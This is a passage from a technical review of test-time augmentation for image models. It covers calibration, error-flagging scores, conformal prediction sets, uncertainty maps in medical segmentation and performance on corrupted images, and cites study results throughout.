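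Two studies of brain-tumour scans also found underconfidence. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50 were both mildly underconfident. Temperature scaling, with an average temperature of 0.62, cut their calibration errors from about 0.07 to 0.02. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), all the models were trained with label smoothing, and their fitted temperatures were between 0.58 and 0.68.

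None of these results comes from test-time augmentation, but they suggest that plain averaging will often move a recent model's confidence in the wrong direction. In a partial counterexample from the first brain-tumour study, averaging predictions made with random units switched off also restored calibration, even though the ordinary predictions were underconfident. This is consistent with the inequality, which compares the average with the individual random passes, not with the ordinary prediction. The same could happen with copies of an image, so a user has to measure the direction of the change.

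The second study also shows that refitting can fail when the test images are harder than the validation images. It fitted the temperatures on validation images that the models classified with 98% to 99% accuracy, then applied them to a harder test set. Calibration error fell in eight of nine runs, for example from 0.062 to 0.031 for a large vision transformer. But the Brier score and log-loss stayed the same or became slightly worse, because the temperatures had made the models too confident for the harder images.

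## Using disagreement between copies to flag doubtful predictions

Many users care more about which predictions to check by hand than about exact probabilities. They need a score that is higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, and several such scores can be computed from the predictions on copies of an image. On most ordinary image sets, these scores have done only slightly better than the classifier's confidence on the original. They help more when the model returns no confidence or when someone has tampered with the image.

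### Four doubt scores

Suppose a classifier separates cats from foxes, and a user runs it on four versions of each of two photographs. The table gives invented probabilities that each version shows a cat.

| | Original | Mirror image | Crop 1 | Crop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable photograph | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Unstable photograph | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The simplest score is the share of versions that get the same label as the original. The second is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. The third is the variance of the predicted class's probability across the versions. The fourth is the mutual information, which subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions from the entropy of their average:

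MI = H(average prediction) − (1/M) Σ H(prediction m)

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that agree with the original | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Variance | 0.0002 | 0.061 |
| Mutual information | 0.0005 | 0.15 |

Both photographs have an average of 0.70, so the entropy of the average is the same for both, while the other three scores differ. However, those three scores don't detect low confidence when it is consistent across versions. If the classifier gave cat a probability of 0.51 on every version, agreement would be perfect and the variance and mutual information would be zero, although the classifier would be almost guessing. Disagreement therefore can't replace confidence, though it may add useful information.

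### Gains over ordinary confidence

Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, tested disagreement on its own. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p_c log(p_c/q_c), to measure how far the prediction q on a copy departs from the prediction p on the original. The divergence between the original and its mirror image is 0.001 for the stable photograph and 0.32 for the unstable one, although the label is cat each time.

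Each method's AUC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong prediction as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. On STL-10, divergence between the predictions for an image and its mirror image had an AUC of 0.809, and ordinary confidence had 0.807. Divergence from the prediction for a grey copy did much worse, at 0.708.

Small networks trained to predict the classifier's errors did better with the logits of the original image and five augmented copies than with the original's logits alone. The copies raised the AUC from 0.813 to 0.846. On ImageNet they helped less, raising it from 0.866 to 0.875.

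Their later method, described in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation* (2020), needs no training. It keeps the label predicted for the original image and uses that label's average probability over all versions of the image as the confidence score. Because the labels don't change, this score and the one it is compared with are tested on the same errors, which avoids the problem with comparing AUCs that Ashukha and colleagues described. The paper uses its own measure, whose values match the AUCs in the appendix.

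| | Classifier accuracy (%) | AUC, original only | AUC, average over versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 93.8 | 0.930 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG | 74.4 | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| SVHN (house numbers), VGG | 89.6 | 0.690 | 0.839 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 0.849 | 0.863 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.7 | 0.858 | 0.869 |
| ImageNet, ResNeXt | 79.3 | 0.862 | 0.873 |

Except on SVHN, the gains are between 0.01 and 0.014. For example, a user might accept only the most confident predictions so that at most 1% of those accepted are wrong. On ImageNet, using the copies lets that user accept 818 more of 49,000 ResNeXt predictions, but takes 24 times the computation.

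On the house numbers, the user could accept 56% of predictions under the same limit, instead of 17%. Ordinary confidence was unusually poor there, which left much more room for improvement. Some of the copies were shifted by up to 14 of the image's 32 pixels. Using the average to choose the labels would have cut accuracy from 89.6% to 76.6%, so a policy that harms classification can still help find errors.

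A more recent comparison is less favourable. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested a consistency score on convolutional networks, vision transformers and ensembles, using natural and medical images. It recommends ordinary confidence, or the gap between the top two logits, for finding errors on clean images. This doesn't necessarily contradict the small gains above, since averaging the probabilities also makes the confidence estimate less noisy, whether or not the labels disagree.

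*When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (Chen, Foit and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the overlap. The researchers ran classifiers on all eight rotations and reflections of each tissue image. They then divided the original's distance from the boundary between its two most likely classes by the spread of the eight versions in the direction of that boundary. If the spread is 0.5, an original at a distance of 2 has a ratio of 4, and few of its versions should cross the boundary. At a distance of 0.4, the ratio is 0.8, and some probably will.

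The overall shift in an image's features barely predicted whether its label would change. But images close to the decision boundary usually get uncertain predictions, and most label changes occurred in images whose original prediction already had high entropy. Making copies of only about 13% of the images, chosen by that entropy, kept most of the gain in accuracy.

#### Images altered to fool the classifier

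An attacker who slightly changes an image's pixels to force a wrong answer can also make the classifier confident in that answer, so confidence is a poor guide to whether the prediction is right. In *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019) compared a classifier's predictions for each attacked image and its mirror image. When the attacker didn't know about this check, the difference between the two predictions detected attacks on ImageNet almost perfectly (AUC close to 1). Stronger attacks made confidence much less useful but hardly affected the check. Attackers who knew about the check had to distort the image visibly to get past it.

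The same score separated ordinary mistakes from correct answers less well. An attack probably depends on the exact arrangement of pixels, which mirroring disturbs, whereas two similar dog breeds still look similar when mirrored.

### Models that return only a label

Some commercial models return a label and no probabilities. Pitas and Arbel (2024), in *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries*, estimate a confidence for such models from the share s of transformed copies that get the original's label. They tried random rotations, elastic distortions, Gaussian noise, and affine changes that combine rotation, shifting and scaling. Their formula is

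confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · Φ⁻¹(s)))

Here Φ⁻¹(s) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a point must be for a share s of a bell curve to lie below it. If the copies scatter around the original in a bell shape, the share that stays on the same side of the class boundary shows how far away the boundary is. The number a is set using labelled images, 1,000 for the CIFAR sets and 5,000 for ImageNet. With a = 1, agreement of 50% gives a confidence of 0.50 and agreement of 90% gives 0.78.

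The paper's baseline is easy to beat because it assigns 100% confidence to every answer. Its calibration error equals the network's error rate, and its AUC is 0.5 since all answers are tied. A fairer baseline gives every answer a confidence equal to the network's accuracy on the labelled images that the method already needs. The last row of the table shows that baseline's Brier score, estimated from the reported accuracies. The other rows are the paper's results for rotations.

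| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random copies per image | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Accuracy, original (%) | 93.7 | 72.4 | 85.3 |
| Accuracy, with rotations (%) | 93.2 | 69.3 | 84.3 |
| AUC, with rotations | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.608 |
| Calibration error, 100% confidence | 0.063 | 0.276 | 0.147 |
| Calibration error, with rotations | 0.028 | 0.044 | 0.128 |
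| Brier score, 100% confidence | 0.126 | 0.553 | 0.295 |
| Brier score, with rotations | 0.117 | 0.481 | 0.290 |
| Brier score, constant confidence equal to accuracy | 0.122 | 0.475 | 0.272 |

Rotated copies did better than a constant confidence on CIFAR-10 but worse on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, partly because rotation reduced accuracy somewhat. The constant should also have a calibration error near zero. The main advantage of the copies is that they can rank predictions by how doubtful they are, which a constant cannot do. This ranking worked fairly well with 10 or 50 copies and poorly with two.

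The kind of transformation also matters. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise gave an AUC of only 0.651. Elastic distortions gave 0.901, slightly better than rotations, but lowered accuracy to 91.9%.

### Sets of labels with a guarantee

As mentioned earlier, conformal classifiers return sets of labels that contain the true class at a rate the user chooses. They express doubt about an image by returning a larger set. The common method works as follows:

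1. Set aside n labelled images that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a score. One choice adds up the predicted probabilities from the likeliest class down to the true one, so a high score means that the classifier ranked the true class low.
3. Sort the scores. For a 90% guarantee, the threshold is the score at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 images, this is the 90th smallest.
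4. For a new image, compute the score that each class would have if it were the true one, and return every class that scores no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.95, and the averaged prediction is 0.60 for cat, 0.32 for fox and 0.08 for dog. The scores are 0.60, 0.92 and 1.00, so the set contains cat and fox. (The versions used in practice add a small random adjustment to the score.)

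The guarantee assumes that the labelled images and the new ones are exchangeable (their order carries no information), which is usually true of images from the same source. It also holds only on average across images, so the prediction sets for one difficult class can miss the true label much more often than the sets do overall.

Shanmugam and colleagues (2025) computed the scores from weighted averages over copies. To keep the guarantee, they fitted the weights on 20% of the labelled images and set the threshold with the rest. If they had used the same images for both steps, the weights would have suited those images better than new ones, and the threshold could have been too low.

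The prediction sets shrank by about 10% on average. The average ImageNet set fell from 5.64 to 4.89 classes at 95% coverage and from 2.55 to 2.31 at 90%. A plain average over a flip and a crop gave nearly the same sizes, 4.91 and 2.33. With a different conformal score, however, the same plain average enlarged the iNaturalist sets from 131.7 to 145.4 classes at 99% coverage.

The prediction sets shrank mostly because averaging tended to move the true class up the ranking, so the sets could leave out more wrong classes. This happened even when the true class stayed far from the top, for instance when it moved from 200th to 100th place. Averaging corrected the predicted label for only 3% of the sets that shrank.

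The researchers also set the threshold on clean images and then tested on images with four kinds of corruption from ImageNet-C. This breaks the exchangeability assumption, and the prediction sets contained the true class less often than the target rate, with or without copies. Using copies made the sets 14% smaller on average without making them miss the true class more often.

### Errors that every copy shares

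Any score based on disagreement misses errors that the model repeats on every copy. In the two-class example from the discussion of calibration, the classifier mislabelled 20 of 100 originals. For ten of them it also mislabelled the mirror image, so comparing the two labels would miss half of the errors. The comparison would also flag ten originals that the classifier had labelled correctly.

The formula for label-only models is least reliable when all the copies agree. Because Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite, it then gives a confidence of 100%, whatever the value of a. A safer figure is the model's accuracy on labelled images for which all the copies agreed, which in the example is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%.

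The ImageNet result for rotations suggests that repeated errors are common. If each image either passed or failed the check, an AUC of 0.608 would mean that wrong answers failed only about 22 percentage points more often than right ones. Most of the errors must then have passed, unless many right answers also failed. Checking more copies would catch more of these errors.

A classifier is less likely to repeat an error on every copy when the copies vary greatly. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made 324 versions of each image by changing the zoom and crop position. ResNet-50 got about 24% of ImageNet images wrong with the usual crop, but only 3.2% wrong on all 324 versions. On harder collections, it got far more images wrong on every version: 33% in ImageNet-A (unusually difficult photographs) and 52% in ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white drawings).

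These figures probably understate the problem for ordinary policies. With 324 attempts, a system guessing at random among 1,000 classes could be right at least once for up to 32% of images, and nobody uses such a large policy in practice. The figures also don't show whether the wrong labels agreed with one another. If those labels differed, a disagreement score could still flag the image.

Better models may repeat a larger share of their errors across copies. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) compared 150 models on three ImageNet test sets and found that the more accurate ones tended to react less to greyscale conversion, with correlations above 0.84. It found a similar relationship for rotation. The study compared models rather than images, so it doesn't show that a stable prediction is more likely to be right. But when a model reacts less to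 a transformation, its predictions for the copies differ less, which leaves less disagreement for flagging doubtful predictions.

#### Unfamiliar inputs

An image from a class the model wasn't trained on will get a wrong label, but its copies may still agree on that label. For example, a classifier trained on horses but not zebras may label every copy of a zebra image as a horse. Labelled images from the training classes can't be used to measure how often this happens.

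In their 2018 paper, Bahat and Shakhnarovich gave STL-10 classifiers a mixture of familiar images and house numbers. They counted misclassified familiar images as unfamiliar, since a user would want to reject those too. For the classifier with standard training, ordinary confidence had an AUC of 0.818. Their error detector, which used copies but was trained only on familiar images, had an AUC of 0.825. Adding unfamiliar images from another collection to the detector's training raised its AUC to 0.898, so most of the improvement came from those added images.

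Unfamiliar classes from the same collection were harder to detect. The researchers trained the classifier without two of the ten STL-10 classes and repeated this for ten different pairs. The average AUC was 0.715 with ordinary confidence and 0.762 with a detector that used copies. The same detector without copies reached only 0.716, so the gain in this test came from the copies.

Medical researchers have used similar scores to decide which images a doctor should see. The review *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* describes a study in which Ayhan and Berens measured the spread of predictions over 128 copies of each retina photograph. Referring the images with the widest spread to an expert improved the AUC on the rest. In a study of skin lesions, also covered in the review, Combalia and colleagues detected unfamiliar images best by combining copies with dropout. Dropout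 switches off random units in the network rather than altering the image, so it may expose some errors that altered copies alone would repeat.

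## Uncertainty maps in medical image segmentation

Surgeons and radiotherapy planners need to know whether a scan shows a tumour and where the tumour ends. Segmentation networks locate the boundary by classifying every pixel, or every voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent) in a CT or MRI volume. The output is a grid of probabilities the size of the image, and the predicted mask consists of the pixels that probably belong to the structure of interest. Test-time augmentation produces one grid for each augmented copy of the image. Averaging the grids can improve the mask, and mapping where they differ can show which parts of it may be wrong.

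### Turning the masks back

A network given a mirrored scan returns a mirrored mask, so the user has to undo each transformation on the corresponding prediction before combining the predictions. For a network f, scan x and transformation t_m, the m-th aligned prediction is t_m⁻¹(f(t_m(x))).

Suppose a scan has six pixels, in two rows of three, and a tumour fills the left column. The table gives invented tumour probabilities.

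| | Top left | Top middle | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom middle | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Mirror image, as predicted | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Mirror image, flipped back | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average after flipping back | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average without flipping back | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
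| Standard deviation after flipping back | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

On the original image, the network wrongly includes the top middle pixel in the tumour. Averaging the predictions after flipping them back leaves that pixel out, but averaging without flipping back spreads the tumour over both sides. The last row is an uncertainty map, and its highest value is at the pixel the network got wrong.

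The usual measure of a mask's quality is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true masks divided by the sum of their sizes. The mask from the original image has three pixels, the true mask has two, and they share two, so the score is 4/5 = 0.8. The averaged mask scores 1.

Flips and quarter turns can be reversed exactly, but rotating a mask by any other angle slightly blurs its borders. The blur can be worth accepting. *Polyp Segmentation with Fully Convolutional Deep Neural Networks* averaged the predictions for 24 copies of each image, rotated in steps of 15 degrees, and the median score of one network rose from 0.90 to 0.92.

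Crops are harder to reverse because they remove voxels. TorchIO, a library for medical images, fills the lost voxels with zeros when it inverts a crop, according to its documentation. A plain average would count those zeros as confident predictions of background, so it is safer to average each voxel only over the copies that contain it. Noise and blur don't move anything, so the user can leave the mask as it is.

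Flipping a predicted mask back restores the position of each structure but does not correct its class label. If the classes are "left kidney" and "right kidney", a network may label the mirrored left kidney as the right one, and that label is still wrong after the mask is flipped back. The user then has to swap the two labels as well, or leave out that flip.

### Mirroring in nnU-Net

Many medical researchers use test-time augmentation without choosing it, because nnU-Net, a popular framework that configures a segmentation network for each new dataset, mirrors its input by default. The network processes a volume in overlapping blocks. In the version that *nnU-Net* (2018) describes, neighbouring blocks overlap by half along each axis, so a central voxel lies in up to eight of them. Each block has eight mirrored versions, giving up to 64 predictions per voxel, or 320 with an ensemble of five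 networks. Predictions are less accurate near the edge of a block, so *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019) gives voxels near the centre more weight. *Optimized U-Net for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2021) uses the same eight mirrored versions and averages the probabilities.

*The ULS23 Challenge* (2024) reports that mirroring usually improves performance, but the organisers of this CT lesion contest switched it off in their baseline because of a strict time limit. Without mirroring, the baseline processed a volume in under two seconds.

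### Gains on cell images

In *Test-time augmentation for deep learning-based cell segmentation on microscopy images*, Moshkov, Mathe and colleagues (2020) measured how much test-time augmentation improved the segmentation of cell nuclei. They ran two kinds of network on each original image, two flipped copies, and copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. U-Net, a standard design for medical segmentation, only separates nuclei from background, so they averaged its probability maps and labelled pixels above 0.5 as nuclei.

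Mask R-CNN outlines each nucleus separately, and averaging pixels across augmented copies of an image could merge two neighbours. The researchers therefore first matched nuclei across copies, treating two outlines as the same nucleus if their shared area was at least half of their combined area. They kept a nucleus if it appeared in most copies and chose its pixels by majority vote.

Test-time augmentation raised Mask R-CNN's average score by 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding it to the best existing method for a 2018 nucleus-finding contest raised that method's score from 0.633 to 0.644. The gain is small, but first and second place in the contest were only 0.017 apart. Most changes were at the borders of nuclei, though averaging sometimes removed a false nucleus or recovered a missed one. Results for some images got slightly worse.

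The U-Net results need more caution. *Author Correction* (Moshkov, Mathe and colleagues, 2021) replaced the published scores, which were wrong. On fluorescence images, averaging slightly worsened the network's results during the first 50 to 100 of its 200 passes through the training data and improved them after that. The original paper had given this range as 30 to 50 passes.

### A model of how the scan was made

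Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, gave the practice a mathematical basis and used it to produce uncertainty maps. They treat the scan X as one of many that the machine could have made of the same patient:

X = T_β(X₀) + e

Here X₀ is a hidden, idealised image. T_β is a spatial transformation with random settings β, such as the patient's orientation, and e is random noise. The method works as follows:

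1. Draw settings β_n and noise e_n from distributions chosen in advance.
2. Subtract the noise from the scan and undo the transformation, which gives one candidate for the hidden image.
3. Run the unchanged network on it.
4. Apply T_β to the predicted mask, which returns it to the scan's own position.
5. Repeat N times, and give each pixel the label that the most runs chose.

The method is Monte Carlo sampling, which uses many random draws to estimate an average that would be too hard to calculate exactly. The random augmentations included flips with probability 0.5, rotations through any angle, scaling by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.

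In practice the procedure is close to ordinary augmentation. The noise is symmetric around zero, so subtracting a random draw has the same effect as adding one, and the network sees a slightly noisier scan rather than a cleaner one. The model does add a principle for choosing an augmentation policy, which is that the copies should vary as much as real scans do.

The noise level may not follow that principle. Wang and colleagues chose 0.05 because smoothing reduced a scan's standard deviation from 1 to about 0.95. But the variances of independent sources add, rather than their standard deviations, so the removed part would have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.31. Smoothing also removes real detail, so 0.31 is probably too high, but 0.05 looks too low.

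Each pixel's value in the uncertainty map is the entropy of its predicted labels across runs. If 15 of 20 runs label a pixel as brain, its entropy is −0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 = 0.56, and an even split gives the maximum of 0.69. Like the agreement score in the previous section, this measure misses low confidence that is the same in every run.

They also score the whole structure by dividing the standard deviation of its measured volume across runs by the mean volume. For volumes of 90, 100 and 110 millilitres, the score is 8.2/100, or about 0.08. A doctor tracking a tumour's growth could use this figure directly. The score doesn't measure disagreement about position, so it would be zero if the runs placed equally large tumours in different places.

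#### Fetal brains and brain tumours

Wang and colleagues tested the method on MRI slices of fetal brains (40 fetuses for training and 16 for testing) and on brain tumour volumes from 285 studies (50 for testing). They compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly on the unaltered scan with random units switched off. Each method used 20 runs for fetal brains and 40 for tumours. The table gives Dice scores in per cent for networks trained with augmentation.

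| | Single prediction | Dropout | Test-time augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal brain, FCN | 92.03 | 92.08 | 92.79 | 92.85 |
| Fetal brain, U-Net | 91.93 | 92.00 | 92.88 | 92.90 |
| Fetal brain, P-Net | 91.98 | 92.01 | 93.05 | 93.14 |
| Tumour, W-Net | 88.76 | 88.92 | 90.07 | 90.35 |
| Tumour, 3D U-Net | 88.43 | 88.52 | 89.41 | 89.60 |
| Tumour, V-Net | 87.44 | 87.56 | 88.38 | 88.57 |

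Test-time augmentation added 0.76 to 1.31 points, while dropout added at most 0.16. Using both was not significantly better than augmentation alone. The predicted outlines also moved closer to the true ones. For the 3D U-Net, the average distance between the predicted and true tumour surfaces fell from 1.82 to 1.45 millimetres.

All six networks gained more, 0.94 to 1.38 points, when they had trained without augmentation, as the earlier variance argument predicts.

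The most cited finding concerns overconfident errors, meaning wrong pixels with low uncertainty. Dropout mostly marked a thin band along the predicted border as uncertain. When a network had wrongly included or missed a whole region, the dropout map often showed that region as certain, while the augmentation map marked much more of it as uncertain. Plots of error rate against uncertainty agree with these examples. The error rate rose steeply even at low uncertainty with dropout, and more slowly with augmentation.

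That evidence is less precise than the Dice scores, since the paper gives no single figure for how well either map ranks wrong pixels above right ones. For whole structures, it reports that the volume score rises more steeply with error under augmentation than under dropout. A steeper slope doesn't make a score better at identifying bad masks, because doubling every value would double the slope without changing the ranking.

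### Which kind of uncertainty do the copies measure?

Researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. If a tumour fades gradually into healthy tissue, expert radiologists will draw different outlines, and training on more scans won't settle which is right. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned. A network trained without scans from a certain machine may handle them badly, and adding them to the training data would help. Hospitals can therefore use epistemic uncertainty to choose which scans to label next.

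Wang and colleagues say that variation across augmented copies is aleatoric because it reflects noise and the patient's position. Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), who present *ValUES*, a framework for testing uncertainty methods in segmentation, argue that it is mainly epistemic. They note that Hu and colleagues had made the same claim earlier, and that neither side had tested its claim.

They argue that a network trained with augmentation learns to give the same answer for every version of a training image. If it learned this perfectly, its predictions on augmented copies of a training image would never disagree. Disagreement on a new image then means that the image differs from the training set, and adding it to the training set would remove the disagreement. They conclude that the uncertainty is epistemic, which by definition means that more data can remove it.

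Disagreement between predictions for augmented copies of a scan depends on the network as well as the scan. Real networks aren't perfectly invariant to every augmentation, but some are designed to be invariant to flips. Their predictions for flipped copies always agree, even when the scan is too blurred for any expert to outline anything.

Kahl and colleagues propose treating the average entropy of the separate predictions as aleatoric uncertainty, and the rest of the averaged prediction's entropy, which is the mutual information from the previous section, as epistemic uncertainty. If a pixel has a probability of 0.5 on every copy, its average entropy is 0.69 and its mutual information is zero, so all its uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If half of the copies give 0.05 and half give 0.95, the average probability is still 0.5, but 0.49 of the 0.69 is mutual information.

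They tested the split on synthetic shapes, on CT scans of lung nodules that four radiologists had outlined, and on street scenes, where they trained on images from a video game and tested on real photographs as well. An aleatoric measure should be high where annotators disagree, and an epistemic one should separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. These are the results for test-time augmentation:

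| | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with annotators' disagreement | | |
| Synthetic shapes | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Lung nodules | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Street scenes | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| AUC for unfamiliar images | | |
| Synthetic shapes | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Lung nodules (new texture) | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Street scenes | 0.67 | 0.94 |

The results support the epistemic interpretation, most clearly on the synthetic shapes. The support is weaker on the lung scans, where disagreement between copies tracked the radiologists' disagreement almost as well as average entropy did. In a second lung test, with malignant nodules as the unfamiliar images, the two measures had nearly equal AUCs (0.87 and 0.86) under one scoring method. Both kinds of uncertainty are high along blurred borders, so the two measures overlap there.

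Researchers still use both readings. *Uncertainty-aware automated labeling of intracranial arteries using deep learning*, a 2026 study, measured the standard deviation over seven rotated and shifted copies and attributed high values largely to variability in the data, such as unusual anatomy. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation* claims only that greater variance indicates greater sensitivity to the chosen transformations. This is the safest description, because the same scan can get a different map if the test-time augmentation policy changes or the model receives more training with augmentation.

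### Comparisons with other methods

Kahl and colleagues also compared the methods on practical tasks. They found that ensembles of five networks were the most reliable overall, and that test-time augmentation was often an alternative that takes less compute. Ensembles were almost always best at detecting badly segmented images, with augmentation close behind. On the street scenes, mutual information detected unfamiliar images with an AUC of 0.94 for augmentation, 0.90 for the ensemble and 0.51 for dropout. On lung nodules with a new texture, the ensemble did better than augmentation, at 0.72 against 0.67. Dropout was at least close to average on calibration, and networks trained specifically to produce several plausible masks were best at reproducing the annotators' disagreement.

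To decide which scans to check, a user has to turn each uncertainty map into a single number, and how they do this can matter as much as the method that produced the map. Adding up the uncertainty of every pixel gives large tumours high scores simply because they have longer borders. Kahl and colleagues tried using the most uncertain small block instead, or averaging only the pixels above a threshold. The better choice depended on the dataset.

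Rescaling uncertainty maps can also cause problems. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) computes a map from four flipped versions of an image, divides it by its own maximum, and uses it to help a second network correct borders. This works within one image, but it gives the most uncertain pixel in every scan the same value, whether the scan is easy or very hard to segment, so the maps can't be used to rank scans by uncertainty.

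#### Retinal vessels

Maganti's *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports the most favourable recent result, for segmenting blood vessels in retinal photographs. The model segmented the original image, two flips and three rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, and the uncertainty score was the variance across these predictions. The table gives the AUC for using this score to distinguish misclassified pixels from correctly classified ones.

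| | Predictions | AUC | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time augmentation | 6 | 0.881 | 0.86 |
| Dropout | 30 | 0.722 | 2.65 |
| Five networks | 5 | 0.833 | 3.90 |

Maganti suggests that errors cluster at vessel edges and thin tips, which are sensitive to rotation, while dropout assigns uncertainty to wide areas. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because elsewhere the paper reports a different AUC for dropout with the same 30 runs, 0.838, and doesn't explain the difference. The test set also has only 20 images.

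Setting aside the most uncertain quarter of each image cut the error rate on the remaining pixels from 6.4% to 1.3%. This has limited practical value because vessels cover only 10% to 15% of such an image, so a doctor who reviewed a quarter of the pixels would be checking an area larger than all the vessels together. Maganti warns that the most dangerous errors, thin vessels that the network confidently labels as background, don't show up on any uncertainty map.

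Results for dropout are also mixed, which is another reason not to rely on one comparison. *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty-Error Correlation* (2025) found that dropout variance was only weakly correlated with errors in brain tumour masks, and called the maps unreliable for locating those errors. By contrast, *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* (2026) found that dropout entropy predicted mask quality in prostate scans, and that dropout's mutual information perfectly separated familiar from unfamiliar scans.

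### Other hospitals and scanners

Maganti also applied the retinal network, without retraining, to two collections from other sources. The Dice score fell from 0.791 to about 0.73, but the AUC for finding errors changed little, from 0.850 to 0.846 and 0.835. Noise and blur lowered both scores more. Even at mild levels, they reduced the AUC from 0.765 to 0.648 and the Dice score from 0.764 to 0.517.

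These figures may describe dropout rather than test-time augmentation. The starting Dice scores of 0.791 and 0.764 match the paper's dropout runs, whereas its augmented runs scored 0.768. The figures still show that an uncertainty map can become less informative as the masks get worse.

*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that was developed at one Chinese hospital and tested on 50 patients from two others. The system combined dropout with five networks to produce its uncertainty maps. Uncertainty and error rate had a rank correlation of 0.74, and an uncertainty threshold set at the first hospital caught 84% of the unreliable masks at the other two. The researchers advise recalibrating the threshold before using it with scanners from other makers or with other types of scan.

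### Effects on doctors

The two recent studies that gave doctors uncertainty maps did not use test-time augmentation to make them. The studies therefore show how these maps can help doctors, but not whether test-time augmentation produces good enough maps.

In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025), four oncologists corrected masks of the prostate and rectum for 35 patients. The uncertainty maps showed the standard deviation across ten nnU-Net models. Three of the oncologists worked 14% to 33% faster with the maps, saving up to two minutes per patient. The fourth only estimated the time and gave the same figure with and without the maps.

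Some of that saving could come from practice, because every oncologist first worked without the maps and then, at least four weeks later, corrected the same masks with them. Confidence did not rise consistently, since one oncologist became more confident and another became less confident.

The maps also changed where the oncologists made corrections. They edited half as many voxels in the most certain areas. This saves time if the segmentation there is right, but errors in those areas could go uncorrected. The oncologists also cautioned that less experienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured regions.

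Duan and colleagues asked nine physicians to review 30 cases, half of them with an uncertainty map. The maps raised average trust in the masks from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and shortened review times, and residents benefited most. The maps marked the faulty region in 80% of obvious failures, but the test included only five such cases. The physicians rated the masks without redrawing them, so the study doesn't show whether the extra trust led to better masks.

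## Plain averaging on corrupted images

Averaging predictions over augmented copies of an image reduces errors on corrupted CIFAR images. On ImageNet-C, however, random crops and some other augmentation policies have done worse than a single prediction. This is probably partly because of how Hendrycks and Dietterich prepared the ImageNet-C images and partly because every copy still contains the corruption.

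### Crops, flips and searched policies

Molchanov and colleagues ran their greedy search on clean images, then tested the resulting policies on corrupted ones. The table gives average error rates (%) for the CIFAR sets, with 100 copies per image, and mean corruption errors for ImageNet-C, with 20 copies per image. Lower is better for both measures.

| | Single prediction | Random crops and flips | Searched policy |
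|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, PreResNet-110 | 10.93 | 9.92 | 9.44 |
| CIFAR-10-C, VGG | 11.65 | 10.07 | 9.72 |
| CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet | 7.96 | 7.11 | 6.72 |
| CIFAR-100-C, PreResNet-110 | 35.31 | 33.54 | 31.88 |
| CIFAR-100-C, VGG | 36.80 | 32.97 | 30.85 |
| CIFAR-100-C, WideResNet | 30.79 | 28.86 | 26.65 |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 68.7 | 70.1 | 67.3 |
| ImageNet-C, EfficientNet-B2 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 63.8 |
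| ImageNet-C, EfficientNet-B5 | 55.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 |

On the CIFAR sets, both policies helped every network, but random crops helped less on corrupted images. Random crops removed 21% of WideResNet's errors on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images and 11% on corrupted ones. The searched policy removed 18% on uncorrupted images and 16% on corrupted ones.

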